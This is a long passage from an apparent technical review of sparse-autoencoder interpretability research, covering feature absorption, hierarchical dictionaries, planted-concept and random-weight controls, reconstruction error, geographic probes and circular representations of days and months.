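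The theory predicts that a larger dictionary can restore a broad feature, but this result suggests that in the strongest example the feature may have recovered because of the higher limit instead. The rerun covered only five dictionary sizes and left out 2,048, where the general feature for A had missed almost two thirds of the words, so it would not have shown a dip confined to that size.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Sparse but Wrong* that a dictionary with too few active features mixes concepts that tend to occur together, because the mixtures improve the reconstruction. Too many active features also led to mixed directions. The right number depends on how many concepts a typical activation contains, which nobody knows for a real model.

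The similarity between the directions of related features may be a useful guide, since it should fall when the limit becomes adequate. The drop in similarity described earlier for first-letter features fits this, although in that case too, both the dictionary size and the number of active features had increased.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* predicts that the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries allow too few active features because their L1 penalty is too high. If so, a weaker penalty could restore a general San Francisco feature. Someone with access to the model could test this by retraining one dictionary with a lower $\lambda$ and counting how many San Francisco texts its best single feature activates on.

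Coverage therefore depends on the number of active features per token as well as on dictionary size. Two dictionaries with a million live features each could differ in whether they have a feature for the whole of London because one allows 50 active features per token and the other 200. If a dictionary lacks a feature for a broad category, changing this setting may produce one without enlarging the dictionary or adding new training text. A missing feature for a rare, narrow category, such as an obscure borough, is more likely to require both.

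### Dictionaries with a built-in hierarchy

Other researchers have changed the autoencoder to make broad features less likely to disappear. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) describe one such design in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. The design arranges features in nested groups, like Russian dolls, with each group containing all the smaller ones. Every group, from the smallest to the full dictionary, has to rebuild the activation on its own.

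In the pet example, the smallest group might have room for only one feature. That feature has to respond to both cats and dogs, because no other feature in its group can. A later cat feature can add detail, but if the pet feature stopped firing on cats, the smallest group's error would rise. Bussmann and colleagues report less absorption than in ordinary dictionaries, but slightly worse reconstruction.

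The nested groups order the features but don't specify which narrow feature belongs to which broad one. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) build this link into the autoencoder in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*. Each broad feature has its own small dictionary of narrower features, which the autoencoder can use only when the broad feature is active, so a cat feature under "pet" could never fire without "pet". Muchane and colleagues report better reconstruction and more interpretable features than with an ordinary autoencoder.

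Neither design uses a list of categories, so the resulting groups may still differ from those in an atlas or a field guide. In *TaxoSAE*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) supply the taxonomy themselves. They stack three autoencoders, one for each level of the taxonomy. The lowest takes as input a language model's activation at the last token of a question, and each higher one takes the reconstruction from the level below. Each category has a reserved feature, called a slot, and each autoencoder also has 10,000 unlabelled features.

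The training data has labels only for the lowest level, such as "cow". To find the target for the level above, the method adds the probabilities of each category's members. If the lowest autoencoder gives cow 0.6, bat 0.1 and eagle 0.3 (invented numbers), then mammal has 0.7 and bird 0.3, so mammal becomes the target. Training therefore teaches the mammal slot to be active whenever the slot for a particular mammal is, which is the rule that absorption breaks.

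Guo and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small with two taxonomies. One covers 18 kinds of biographical fact, such as birth city and employer. The other has 18 animals in six classes and two top-level groups. As a baseline, they used autoencoders trained without labels and picked the feature that best separated each category from the others. The table shows the accuracy for animals at each level, alongside the score for random guessing among that level's categories.

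| Question about | Level read | Guessing | Unlabelled features | TaxoSAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| an animal | animal | 5.6% | 60.7% | 84.3% |
| an animal | class | 16.7% | 53.1% | 86.9% |
| an animal | top-level group | 50% | 50.5% | 90.3% |
| a class | class | 16.7% | 22.5% | 47.9% |
| a class | top-level group | 50% | 64.7% | 86.6% |
| a top-level group | top-level group | 50% | 43.2% | 50.6% |

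For questions about particular animals, the labelled slots were clearly better at every level. For questions about a top-level group itself (last row), the method did no better than guessing between the two groups, even though it usually chose the right group for a cow or an eagle. The slot had learned to detect animals in the group but did not reliably detect the group's name. In the biographical taxonomy, which has three top-level categories, the corresponding accuracy was 87.8%.

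The method also classified animals that had no slot of their own. For 24 animals outside the training set, it picked the right class on 63.9% of questions and the right top-level group on 76.1%, compared with 26.0% and 56.8% for the unlabelled features. A beetle could activate the insect slot even when the honeybee was the only insect with its own slot. This result is more useful for a catalogue than the scores on known animals, because no list will include every species.

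Editing the slots worked best for removing categories. Switching off a category's slot left at most 2% of answers about that category correct, while 91% to 100% of answers to the other questions were still correct. Switching off the unlabelled feature for a class of animals left only 43% of the answers about other classes intact. Replacing one class with another succeeded in only 27.6% of cases using slots, compared with 25.5% using unlabelled features, although the gap was wider in the biographical taxonomy (41.8% with slots and 12.2% with unlabelled features).

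The labels seem to account for much of the success in reading categories. Guo and colleagues also tried a single autoencoder with labelled slots for all levels, and it read the categories about as well as the stack did. It was far worse at swapping one fact for another, succeeding 5.5% of the time compared with 84.7% for the stack, and its levels did not stay consistent after an edit.

These experiments can't show what hierarchy a language model learns from ordinary text, because Guo and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on the facts and on which category belongs to which before training the autoencoders. They repeated the biographical test on a newer model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with similar results. Both taxonomies have far fewer categories than the GBIF test, which has 499 groups of organisms. The design suits someone who already has a taxonomy and wants to find it in a model's activations. It is less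 suitable for measuring a dictionary's coverage, since every category on the list gets a slot whether or not an unlabelled dictionary would have found it.

According to *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, special designs may become less necessary as ordinary dictionaries grow, if those dictionaries allow enough active features. Its results for prefixes and organisms support this for embedding models. A direct comparison would be to train an ordinary and a nested dictionary on the same text generator, with the same size and number of active features, and test both on the GBIF groups. If the ordinary dictionary's legume feature activated on as many legumes as the nested one's, the extra structure would add little for this purpose.

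## Planted concepts and random controls

A database such as GBIF lists the organisms that biologists have named, not the concepts in a language model. A feature that matches no entry in any such database may represent a real concept without a name, or it may be an accident of training. Measuring what share of a model's concepts a dictionary contains would require a complete list of those concepts, and nobody has one for any language model.

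Researchers have two partial substitutes for a full list of a model's concepts. They can generate artificial activations from concepts they planted, so they know every concept in the data. They can also replace part of the autoencoder, or the whole language model, with random numbers and repeat the usual tests. If the random version scores about as well as the real one, a high score on that test is weak evidence that a dictionary has found the model's concepts.

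### 3,200 planted concepts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) gave each of 3,200 planted concepts a random direction in a 100-dimensional space. They built each artificial activation by adding up about 20 of these directions, with strengths mostly near 1. Each concept appeared independently of the others.

They trained four designs on this data: TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. Each dictionary had exactly 3,200 features and a target of 20 active ones, so it had room for every concept. Dictionaries for real models never have this advantage. On the other hand, the data had 32 concepts per dimension, far more than the two or so typically used in earlier planted tests.

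In one version of the data, each concept occurred in one of every 160 activations. In the other, frequencies ranged from about one in 16 to one in 316,000, which is closer to the long tail of rare concepts in real text.

| Design | Concepts recovered, equal frequencies | Concepts recovered, long-tailed frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

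When the planted concepts were equally frequent, only 3 of the 3,200 planted directions had a BatchTopK feature with a cosine similarity above 0.8. When their frequencies followed a long tail, almost all the concepts that the dictionaries recovered were among the most frequent. Matryoshka recovered a few more of medium frequency but missed some of the most frequent ones.

The explained variance did not reveal these failures. When concept frequencies had a long tail, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, although TopK had recovered about five times as many concepts as the others. Even when frequencies were equal, the three designs that found almost no concepts explained about 67%. Templeton and colleagues reported at least 65% for the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, a figure that is evidently compatible with very different levels of recovery.

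The planted frequencies help explain this. They are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the most frequent 8% of concepts account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the most frequent 43% for almost 99%. A dictionary can therefore miss most of the concepts and still have the right direction for most of what it has to rebuild. Features that mix several concepts can help rebuild some of the rest.

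If the dictionaries had recovered concepts strictly in order of frequency, the cut-off would have been about one in 1,100 for TopK and one in 35 for the other designs. Under the rule from Claude 3 Sonnet, a concept has an even chance of being recovered when its frequency is roughly one over the number of live features, which would be one in 3,200 here. The gap may not mean much, because one test identifies hits by comparing directions and the other by using descriptions. In both tests, the dictionaries tended to recover common concepts first.

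Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's lead to its fixed limit on every input, which leaves fewer alternative ways to rebuild the activations. The lead is a little surprising, because the number of concepts in the data varied, typically between about 15 and 25. The other designs can adapt to that variation, but their flexibility apparently hurt more than it helped.

The results may also be worse than they would be in a real model, because the planted space is crowded. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1. With 20 concepts present at strength 1, an absent concept then has a false signal of about √20 × 0.1, or 0.45. This signal will exceed 1 for about 40 of the 3,180 absent concepts, so an encoder that used the true directions would often pick the wrong concepts. The same rough estimate for the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 of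 73,728 random directions active, gives about five absent concepts with a false signal above 1. Crowding can't be the whole explanation, though, since TopK recovered nearly everything in the same space when the frequencies were equal.

Real concepts also tend to occur together, as Belgium and Brussels do. Korznikov and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's 2026 synthetic benchmark with correlated concepts. The average cosine similarity between a planted concept and its closest feature was 0.64 for TopK with 20 active features and 0.83 with 100. For the other designs, it was 0.31 to 0.44 with 20 active features and 0.38 to 0.50 with 100.

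### Planted tests with better recovery

Other planted tests have given much better results, at least under the right settings. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proposes a training method called group bias adaptation, which divides the features into groups and assigns each group a target firing frequency, such as one input in 10, one in 100 or one in 1,000. Every 50 training steps, the method measures how often each feature fires and lowers the bias of any feature that exceeds its target. Each group therefore learns concepts of roughly its own frequency, and common concepts can't take up the whole dictionary.

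Lamsiyah and colleagues summarise an experiment with this method on 128 planted concepts, in which a match required a similarity of 0.9:

| Training method | Setting | Concepts recovered |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 20 active features | 98.4% |
| TopK | 50 active features | 23.4% |
| Group bias adaptation | targets cover the planted frequencies | 100% |
| Group bias adaptation | targets do not fit the planted frequencies | 3.9% |

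The better results come from a much smaller problem, with 128 concepts instead of 3,200, but with a stricter definition of a match, 0.9 instead of 0.8. The differences within the experiment are as large as any between the two studies. TopK fell from 126 concepts to 30 when the number of active features was too high, and group bias adaptation fell from all 128 to 5 when its targets were wrong.

The number of active features also mattered in the simulations in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, though there was some leeway. The simulations did far better than the paper's theorem guarantees. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* describes them as broadly in line with the common practice of allowing more active features in larger dictionaries. The paper's dictionaries for real embedding models give limited support for this practice. Raising the number to 128 for the Nemotron model lowered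 the share of persistent directions from 50.6% to 41.0% in the smallest dictionary but raised it from 38.9% to 41.5% in one of 32,768 features.

Three factors therefore seem to explain most of the disagreement: how unequal the concept frequencies are, whether the number of active features suits the data, and how the design divides its features between common and rare concepts. Researchers can set the second and third correctly in a planted test because they know the planted concepts, but they would have to guess for Claude or Gemma. The good results show that sparse autoencoders can recover a complete list of concepts, but not that any existing dictionary is likely to have done so.

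Group bias adaptation could reserve one group of features for very rare concepts, such as the missing boroughs and plant genera, but it would have trouble with the rarest of them because it has to measure how often each feature fires. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* measures this on the largest batch that fits into the hardware's memory. If a borough comes up once in 10 million tokens, a batch of a million tokens would usually not mention it, and the method could hardly distinguish a good feature for that borough from a dead one.

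### Dictionaries with frozen parts

Real activations have no list of planted concepts, so Korznikov and colleagues used random controls. They trained ordinary dictionaries on two layers of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 features each, and on one layer of Llama-3-8B, with 131,072 features. For each dictionary, they also trained versions in which some part was kept at or near its random starting values. All versions were trained on the same text in the same order.

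With a frozen decoder, the features keep random directions, and only the encoder learns. With a frozen encoder, random weights determine which texts give a feature a high score, and training can adjust only the feature's threshold and direction. The soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stays at 0.8 or above.

In the paper's headline results, the frozen versions scored close to fully trained dictionaries, with 0.87 against 0.90 for description scoring, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. Sparse probing picks the one feature whose strength differs most between texts with and without some property, such as being in French, and measures how well a simple classifier can detect the property from that feature. The causal editing score comes from the RAVEL test, which measures whether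 an edit can change one fact about a city without changing others.

However, the frozen scores come from different versions. The table shows BatchTopK dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with an average of 160 active features.

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
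| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No frozen version matches the trained dictionary in every column. The 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder, and the 0.73 for editing comes from the soft-frozen one. Across all layers, models and designs, with three runs each, the trained dictionaries were significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on probing in 21 of 30, and on editing in 20 of 30. "Match" therefore overstates the overall result, although some gaps are small.

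The scores show that a dictionary can do well on these tests even when its directions are far from any concept. A description score of 0.9 or a good probing result is therefore not enough to show that a feature points in a direction the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues say explicitly that they are criticizing the tests, not passing a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

By description score, the features of trained dictionaries are better than random ones. The score depends only on which texts activate a feature, and the encoder in the soft-frozen version could still learn that. The frozen encoder is the fairer control because it makes the activation patterns random. The trained dictionary averaged 0.90, while only about 30% of features with the frozen encoder scored above 0.7, so evidently only a minority of random patterns are easy to describe.

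The soft-frozen directions can also move more than their name suggests. A direction can have a similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point and 0.6 to a concept at a right angle to that point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that the chance of any feature in the Gemma dictionary being able to reach a given concept's exact direction is below one in 10³⁰⁰, but a feature doesn't need the exact direction to change the model's answer. The part of its direction along the concept can still change the answer, while the random part probably has little effect on the output.

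A follow-up with tighter limits fits this explanation fairly well. When the required similarity to the starting point rose from 0.8 to 0.95, the highest possible similarity to a concept fell from 0.6 to about 0.31, and the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68. With the decoder directions completely frozen, the score was 0.55, barely better than the score of about 0.50 for making no edit.

This baseline also matters for interpreting results from the other layers. On layer 19 of Gemma and on Llama, even the trained dictionaries scored only between 0.51 and 0.53 for editing, and their frozen versions scored just below that. Because the trained dictionaries hardly work there either, the small gap is little evidence of how much they have learned.

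Korznikov and colleagues give another reason to think that ordinary training changes directions less than one might expect. In one JumpReLU run, the dictionary explained 80% of the variance after 5% of training, when most directions were still close to their random starting points, and 86% at the end. Their published comparison of directions with their starting points stops at 10% of training, so it does not show how far the finished directions had moved.

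They recommend training frozen versions alongside any new design and comparing them on each test separately. The same control would be useful for coverage counts. For example, someone could count the London boroughs found in a trained Gemma dictionary and in one with a frozen encoder. If the frozen encoder's random activation patterns produced half as many hits, about half of the trained dictionary's hits could be due to luck or a lenient test.

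### Features of an untrained language model

A frozen autoencoder still works on the activations of a model that has learned from text. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead and trained ordinary TopK dictionaries on what remained. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in several versions:

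- the normal trained model,
- one in which random numbers with the same average and spread replace all the weights,
- one that keeps the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) but randomises everything else,
- the model as it was before any training,
- and, as a noise control, the trained model with a new random vector for each token every time it occurs.

They scored descriptions by fuzzing, using the probability that a correctly marked example ranks above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped in every layer they tested, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower, which agrees with the clear difference that Bricken and colleagues had found in a one-layer model.

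A sparse autoencoder can find an interpretable Belgium feature even in a model with random weights, which contains no information about Belgium. The word "Belgium" has the same vector each time it enters the model, and random layers largely preserve the difference between it and other words, so the autoencoder can pick up this difference. In the noise control, the same word has a new vector on each occurrence, which removes the consistent difference and makes the features impossible to describe.

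Heap and colleagues looked for a difference that the description scores had missed by measuring how widely a feature's activity is spread over different tokens. They used entropy, which is 0 bits if all the activity is on one token and 3 bits if it is divided equally among eight. Entropy was low in the randomised models, so most features responded to one or a few tokens. In the trained models it rose from layer to layer, which suggests that later features depend less on particular words. The noise control also had high entropy, so high entropy alone is not a sign of abstraction.

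This gives a way to sort the place and species features. A model with random weights could produce a feature that fires only on the word "Belgium", but could not plausibly produce one that also fires on a text about waffles and 500 days without a government, or one that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in Greek and in photographs. There is no such evidence for the street feature in layer 1 of GPT-2. The evidence for the milkvetch features is mixed, since they respond to shared spelling but also to locoweed.

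Heap and colleagues cite a study in which models trained on chess games, unlike language models, yielded much more meaningful features than models with random weights. They suggest that language is a special case because many concepts have their own rare words, so a record of which words occurred is already a rough record of concepts. In chess, a useful concept such as a knight fork need not be rare or have its own symbol.

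It is unclear how much of the sparse structure comes from the text and how much from the network. Random layers may pass on the text's structure or add some of their own. Heap and colleagues use small artificial networks to show that both are possible, but do not determine which explanation is correct. In either case, a catalogue drawn from a trained model probably contains many features that reflect the model's vocabulary more than its training, and a high average description score does not show how many.

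### Chance matches in large dictionaries

Larger dictionaries also match more concepts by chance. In a study by Klotz and colleagues, untrained image dictionaries matched the picture labels steadily better as their size increased from 128 to 4,096 features, for both picture collections and both image models.

Luck can produce this. Suppose a concept is present in 10 of 1,000 texts, and each feature is active on 10 texts picked at random. A feature that is active on three of the concept's texts has an F1 of 0.30. The chance that a given feature matches three or more is about 0.008%, so a dictionary of 128 features would almost never contain one, but a dictionary of 131,072 would contain about 11. A search for the best match would return one of these, even though it has nothing to do with the concept.

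More text makes such coincidences much rarer. With 100 relevant texts out of 10,000, a random feature active on 100 texts would almost never include 30 of the relevant ones. Scoring a feature on texts that were not used to choose it also helps, as in the test on prefixes, cities and organisms. The probing test of Korznikov and colleagues has a similar weakness, since it picks one feature out of tens of thousands. They suspect this is one reason their frozen dictionaries scored so well. The properties they test for are also broad, such as language or news topic, so many features could correlate with them.

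Klotz and colleagues found that trained dictionaries still matched the labels clearly better than the untrained one. The difference was even clearer when they edited the pictures. They used an image generator to change a single property, for example turning a bird's plain belly into a striped one, and checked whether the features matched to "striped" switched on and those matched to "plain" switched off. The untrained dictionary scored close to zero because its matches had arisen by chance and did not follow the change.

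The same test exposed a problem in some trained dictionaries. For TopK dictionaries trained on bird pictures with the image model CLIP, the match with the labels improved as the dictionaries grew to 2,048 features, but the response to edited pictures peaked early and then fell sharply. Anyone comparing only the label matches would have chosen a larger dictionary, even though its features followed the property less reliably. The effect varied with the dictionary design and the image model, and these dictionaries are far smaller than those for Claude.

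For places, the equivalent of an edited picture is an edited sentence, which is easy to write. One could replace Belgium with the Netherlands in a few hundred sentences, change nothing else, and count how often the Belgium feature switches off and the Netherlands feature switches on. Some of the sentence pairs should change only a description of the country, such as the name of its capital or king, to test whether the features respond to more than the country's name.

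## What the model represents outside the dictionary

An activation can hold information that no feature in a dictionary represents. One sign of this is that dictionaries don't fully reconstruct activations. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries left up to 35% of the variance unexplained.

The 35% of variance that the dictionary leaves unexplained must come mostly from things that affect many tokens. If a London borough comes up once in 10 million tokens, failing completely on every mention would lower explained variance by only about 0.00001 percentage points. The 35% is therefore not the share of the model's concepts that the dictionary is missing.

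### The structure of the reconstruction error

The error is the difference between the activation and its reconstruction, $e=x-\hat{x}$. Gao and colleagues found that the error shrinks as the dictionary grows, but approaches a limit above zero. They suspected that activations also contain something denser than sparse features, such as random noise.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this remainder in public dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They collected about 247,000 activations and used 150,000 of them to fit a linear map from the activation to the error:

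$$e\approx Bx+c.$$

A linear map can accurately predict the dictionary's error from the activation if the dictionary misses whole directions. For example, if a dictionary rebuilds the first two numbers of a three-number activation exactly but ignores the third, the error is always $(0,0,x_3)$, and a linear map predicts it perfectly. Errors from the encoder picking the wrong features are harder to predict because they change abruptly when a score crosses a threshold.

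On the remaining activations, the map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary. Engels and colleagues checked that the map was not just undoing the shrinkage of feature strengths. They conclude that dictionaries mostly fail to learn some large parts of the space.

In the middle layers, larger dictionaries with the same number of active features had smaller errors, and less of the error was linear. The nonlinear part stayed at about the same share of the activation's total variance. With invented figures, a small dictionary might leave 30% of the variance unexplained (18% linear, 12% nonlinear), and a larger one 20% (8% linear, 12% nonlinear). If the trend continues, making the dictionary larger will never remove the nonlinear part. The fitted curves suggest that some linear error would also remain, but that extrapolates well beyond the sizes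 tested.

Sparse features missing from the dictionary are more likely to be in the linear part of the reconstruction error than in the nonlinear part. When the researchers trained a new autoencoder on each part, the one for the nonlinear part reconstructed its input less well, and its features were harder to interpret. The model still uses both parts, since leaving either out worsened its predictions roughly in proportion to the size of that part. A slower search for the best feature strengths reduced the nonlinear error only slightly, so a poor encoder is not the main cause of that error.

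Larger dictionaries tend to have high errors on the same tokens as smaller ones. In Gemma 2 9B, multiplying a small dictionary's error on each token by a constant predicted much of the variation in a larger dictionary's errors.

Some recent dictionaries leave less variance unexplained. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) analysed only those dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B that explained more than 85% of the variance. The model, layer and numbers of active features differ from those for Claude, so this figure doesn't establish a trend.

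### Latitude and longitude

A probe can test for a particular concept in the whole activation, including the part that a dictionary fails to reconstruct. It needs labelled examples, which are easy to get for places because their coordinates are known.

The best-known geographic probes come from Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They compiled 39,585 place names from around the world, 29,997 from the United States and 19,838 from New York City. The names included cities, lakes, buildings, schools and bridges. They ran each name through the open Llama 2 models and saved the activation on its last token. They then fitted a ridge regression, which predicts latitude and longitude as weighted sums of the activation's numbers:

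$$\hat{W}=\arg\min_W\ \lVert Y-AW\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W\rVert^2.$$

Each row of $A$ is the activation for one place, the same row of $Y$ holds its coordinates, and $\lambda$ discourages large weights. The table shows $R^2$, the share of variance in the coordinates that the probe predicts for places it was not trained on.

| Model | World | United States | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.881 | 0.799 | 0.219 |
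| Llama 2 13B | 0.896 | 0.825 | 0.237 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.911 | 0.864 | 0.359 |

Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network hardly improved the fit, and made it slightly worse for New York City. A weighted sum therefore recovers location about as well as a more flexible method. The fit improved through the first half of the layers and then levelled off.

A good fit does not mean that the model has a direction for latitude. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a probe could build one from country features:

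$$\text{latitude}\approx 51\,z_{\text{Belgium}}+65\,z_{\text{Iceland}}-2\,z_{\text{Rwanda}}+\dots,$$

where each $z$ is 1 for places in that country and 0 for all others. This would put every place at the centre of its country, although the model would only know which country it is in. The probe would have learned the map from the labels.

"Language Models Represent Space and Time" tested whether a model has only unrelated country features by leaving one country at a time out of a probe's training data. If the features were unrelated, a probe trained without Belgian places would have no weight for Belgium, and its predictions there would be no better than chance. The error for each place was the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Chance would give 0.5. For Llama 2 70B, the error was 0.071 with the country in the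 training data and 0.164 without it. The probe tended to put unseen countries in the right direction relative to other places, but not at the right coordinates.

The researchers call this weak evidence for a real map, because the model could have features for regions that cross borders. In New York City, the error with a borough left out was 0.433, not much better than guessing. The researchers also found single neurons whose values followed latitude or longitude, and changed those values to test the neurons' role.

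Later work has shown that the spelling of the names explains part of the fit. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measures how well spelling alone, such as the name of a state, predicts location. Spelling accounted for half to two-thirds of the $R^2$ for world and US places, and the probes recovered 63% to 77% of what spelling left unexplained. For instance, if spelling alone gave an $R^2$ of 0.55 and the probe 0.88, the probe would recover 0.33 of the remaining 0.45, or 73%. The model's information about the location of world and US places therefore goes beyond spelling. For New York City, spelling remained a strong predictor, plausibly because many names include a borough or a number.

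Other studies have extended the probes to more models and to relations between places. *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* (2024) applied the world test to models of many sizes. Radouane, Moreno and Tamine (2026), in *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models*, tested whether Llama, Mistral and Qwen models represent the direction and distance between two British electoral wards, and whether one contains or borders the other. In most of the models, linear probes for these relations generalized well to wards in a region outside the training data, but did consistently worse in the Mistral models.

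The models' answers were less reliable than the probe results suggest. Their accuracy on multiple-choice questions was moderate, but they often gave contradictory answers to a yes-or-no question and its opposite, such as whether one ward is east of another and whether it is west of it. Adding the measured distance and the cut-off between "close" and "far" to the question did not help. A probe can therefore find geographic information that the model does not use consistently.

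None of these studies shows that a dictionary lacks information about location. Features for countries and regions could together encode most of it, even if no single feature represents latitude. One could test this by fitting the same probe to a dictionary's reconstructions. If the probe predicted location much less accurately from these than from the original activations, the dictionary would have lost some of that information.

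### Probes against features

Probes on the activations tend to work better than dictionaries for detecting a concept that one can already name. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, summarise two large comparisons from 2025. In one, Kantamneni and colleagues put together 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. For each task, they trained one classifier on Gemma 2 9B's activations and another on dictionary features. They also tried small training sets, unequal numbers of positive and negative examples, and wrong labels. The classifiers trained on features did not outperform those trained on activations in any of these settings.

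The other comparison, by Wu and colleagues, covered 500 concepts in Gemma 2 2B. At least four simpler methods detected concepts better than the dictionary did, including a probe and asking a language model whether the text contained the concept. Prompting and fine-tuning also worked better than the dictionary for steering the model's output toward a concept.

An encoder computes its features from the activation, so they can't contain more information than the activation does. They could still make that information easier to learn from a few examples, which is why the results with small training sets are evidence against them. But a dictionary can have a good feature for a concept even when a probe on the activation is more accurate, because the difference may be small.

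Peng and colleagues reply that detection is the wrong use for dictionaries. In detection and steering, the researcher supplies the concept. A dictionary is more useful when the researcher has a question and doesn't know which concept will answer it. For example, a researcher can search thousands of features for those that predict which headlines get more clicks. The search may turn up a familiar concept, such as surprise, but to find it with a probe, someone would have had to think of surprise and label examples of it first.

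Their examples include features of news headlines about protest or economic inequality, and features of speeches in the US Congress about the national debt or the postal service. One feature from a language model responds to the Byzantine Empire in English, French and Spanish. The distinction fits the unexpected features that researchers had found by browsing. (Three of the researchers also wrote *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, which argues for larger dictionaries.)

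The reply defends dictionaries as a source of ideas, but not as complete lists. If the concept that best predicts clicks has no feature, the search will return something correlated with it, and the result won't show that this happened. The borough test uses known concepts, so a dictionary could fail it badly and still be useful for discovery. The distinction between discovering concepts and working with known ones is not absolute, because Peng and colleagues cite newer studies in which dictionaries did better on known concepts, especially when cost matters.

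### Days and months in circles

Some concepts may not fit a single direction at all. The days of the week are a natural example, because Sunday leads back to Monday. If they lay along a line, the two would be at opposite ends. On a circle, day $k$ of the week can have the position

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right),$$

and moving two days ahead is a rotation by two sevenths of a full turn.

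In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to search for concepts represented in several dimensions. They call such a representation irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into independent parts or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude could be reducible, because one can vary without the other. The coordinates of a point on a circle are not independent, because each limits the other to at most two values.

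A sparse autoencoder can't represent a circle with one feature. It tends to learn many directions around the circle, each for a small part of it, because this keeps the number of active features low. Researchers therefore grouped features with similar directions, rebuilt activations from one group at a time, and examined the resulting shapes. They found circles for days, months and the years of the 20th century in GPT-2 small, and for days and months in Mistral 7B.

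To find out whether models use the circles, the researchers asked them questions such as what day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. On similar questions about months, Mistral got 125 of 144 right and Llama got 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 of the day questions and 10 of the month questions right, so having a circle is not enough to do the arithmetic.

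They then moved the starting day to a different day's position on the circle while the model ran. To do this, they fitted the circle using the five directions in which the activations varied most, set the position to the new day's, and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the questions. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the new day. The effect was clearest for days of the week.

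Edits in the plane found through the dictionary also worked. The researchers subtracted the new answer's logit (the model's raw score for that answer) from the original answer's, so a negative result means the edit succeeded. The dictionary's plane was slightly less effective than a circle fitted directly to the activations in layer 8 of Mistral, where both were found (−2.01 versus −2.58). But the plane transferred much better to layer 6, where it gave −2.32 and the circle gave about 0.03.

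The edit averages out everything else, so it shows that the circle is enough to change the answer, but not that the model normally relies on it alone. Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable shapes. They don't know whether such shapes are rare, whether they have more than two dimensions, or whether the search missed them.

For a catalogue, the missing order of the days is a bigger problem than the missing days. A dictionary with seven directions spaced evenly around the circle would have a feature for every day and pass a coverage test on days of the week, but none of the seven labels would record that Tuesday follows Monday. That information is in the relations between the directions. Neighbouring days have a cosine similarity of 0.62, and days three apart have a cosine similarity of −0.90.

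### Can a dictionary capture a curve?

Bhalla and colleagues looked for more such shapes in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. Activations for days, colours, temperatures and ages lay on smooth curves or surfaces, which they call manifolds. When they moved an activation gradually along a curve, for example from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly.

Ideally, a dictionary would use one small group of features for each curve. A circle lies in a plane, for example, so the same few features could rebuild every point on it, with only their strengths changing. The researchers call this capture. At the other extreme, called shattering, each feature covers its own stretch of the curve and almost never fires with the others. Dilution falls in between, with many partly redundant features that overlap.

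Researchers trained five dictionary designs, including TopK and Matryoshka, with 64, 128 or 256 active features. For each curve, they added the most useful features one at a time and measured how well the group reconstructed the curve. The fit kept improving well beyond the number of dimensions the curve occupied, which suggests dilution. For the curve representing calendar years, most dictionaries had some features for the last digit, which fired every ten years, and others for the decade. Someone who found only the feature for years ending in 7 would probably not guess that it belongs to a timeline.

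One can try to reassemble the groups afterwards. Bhalla and colleagues used the Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets. It assigns each pattern of active and inactive features a probability:

$$p(s)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j+\sum_i h_is_i\Big).$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is active and −1 if not, and $h_i$ accounts for how often it fires. Two features tend to fire together if $J_{ij}$ is positive and to exclude each other if it is negative. Either sign can indicate that two features belong to the same curve, since features for different parts of it, such as Monday and Thursday, may seldom fire together.

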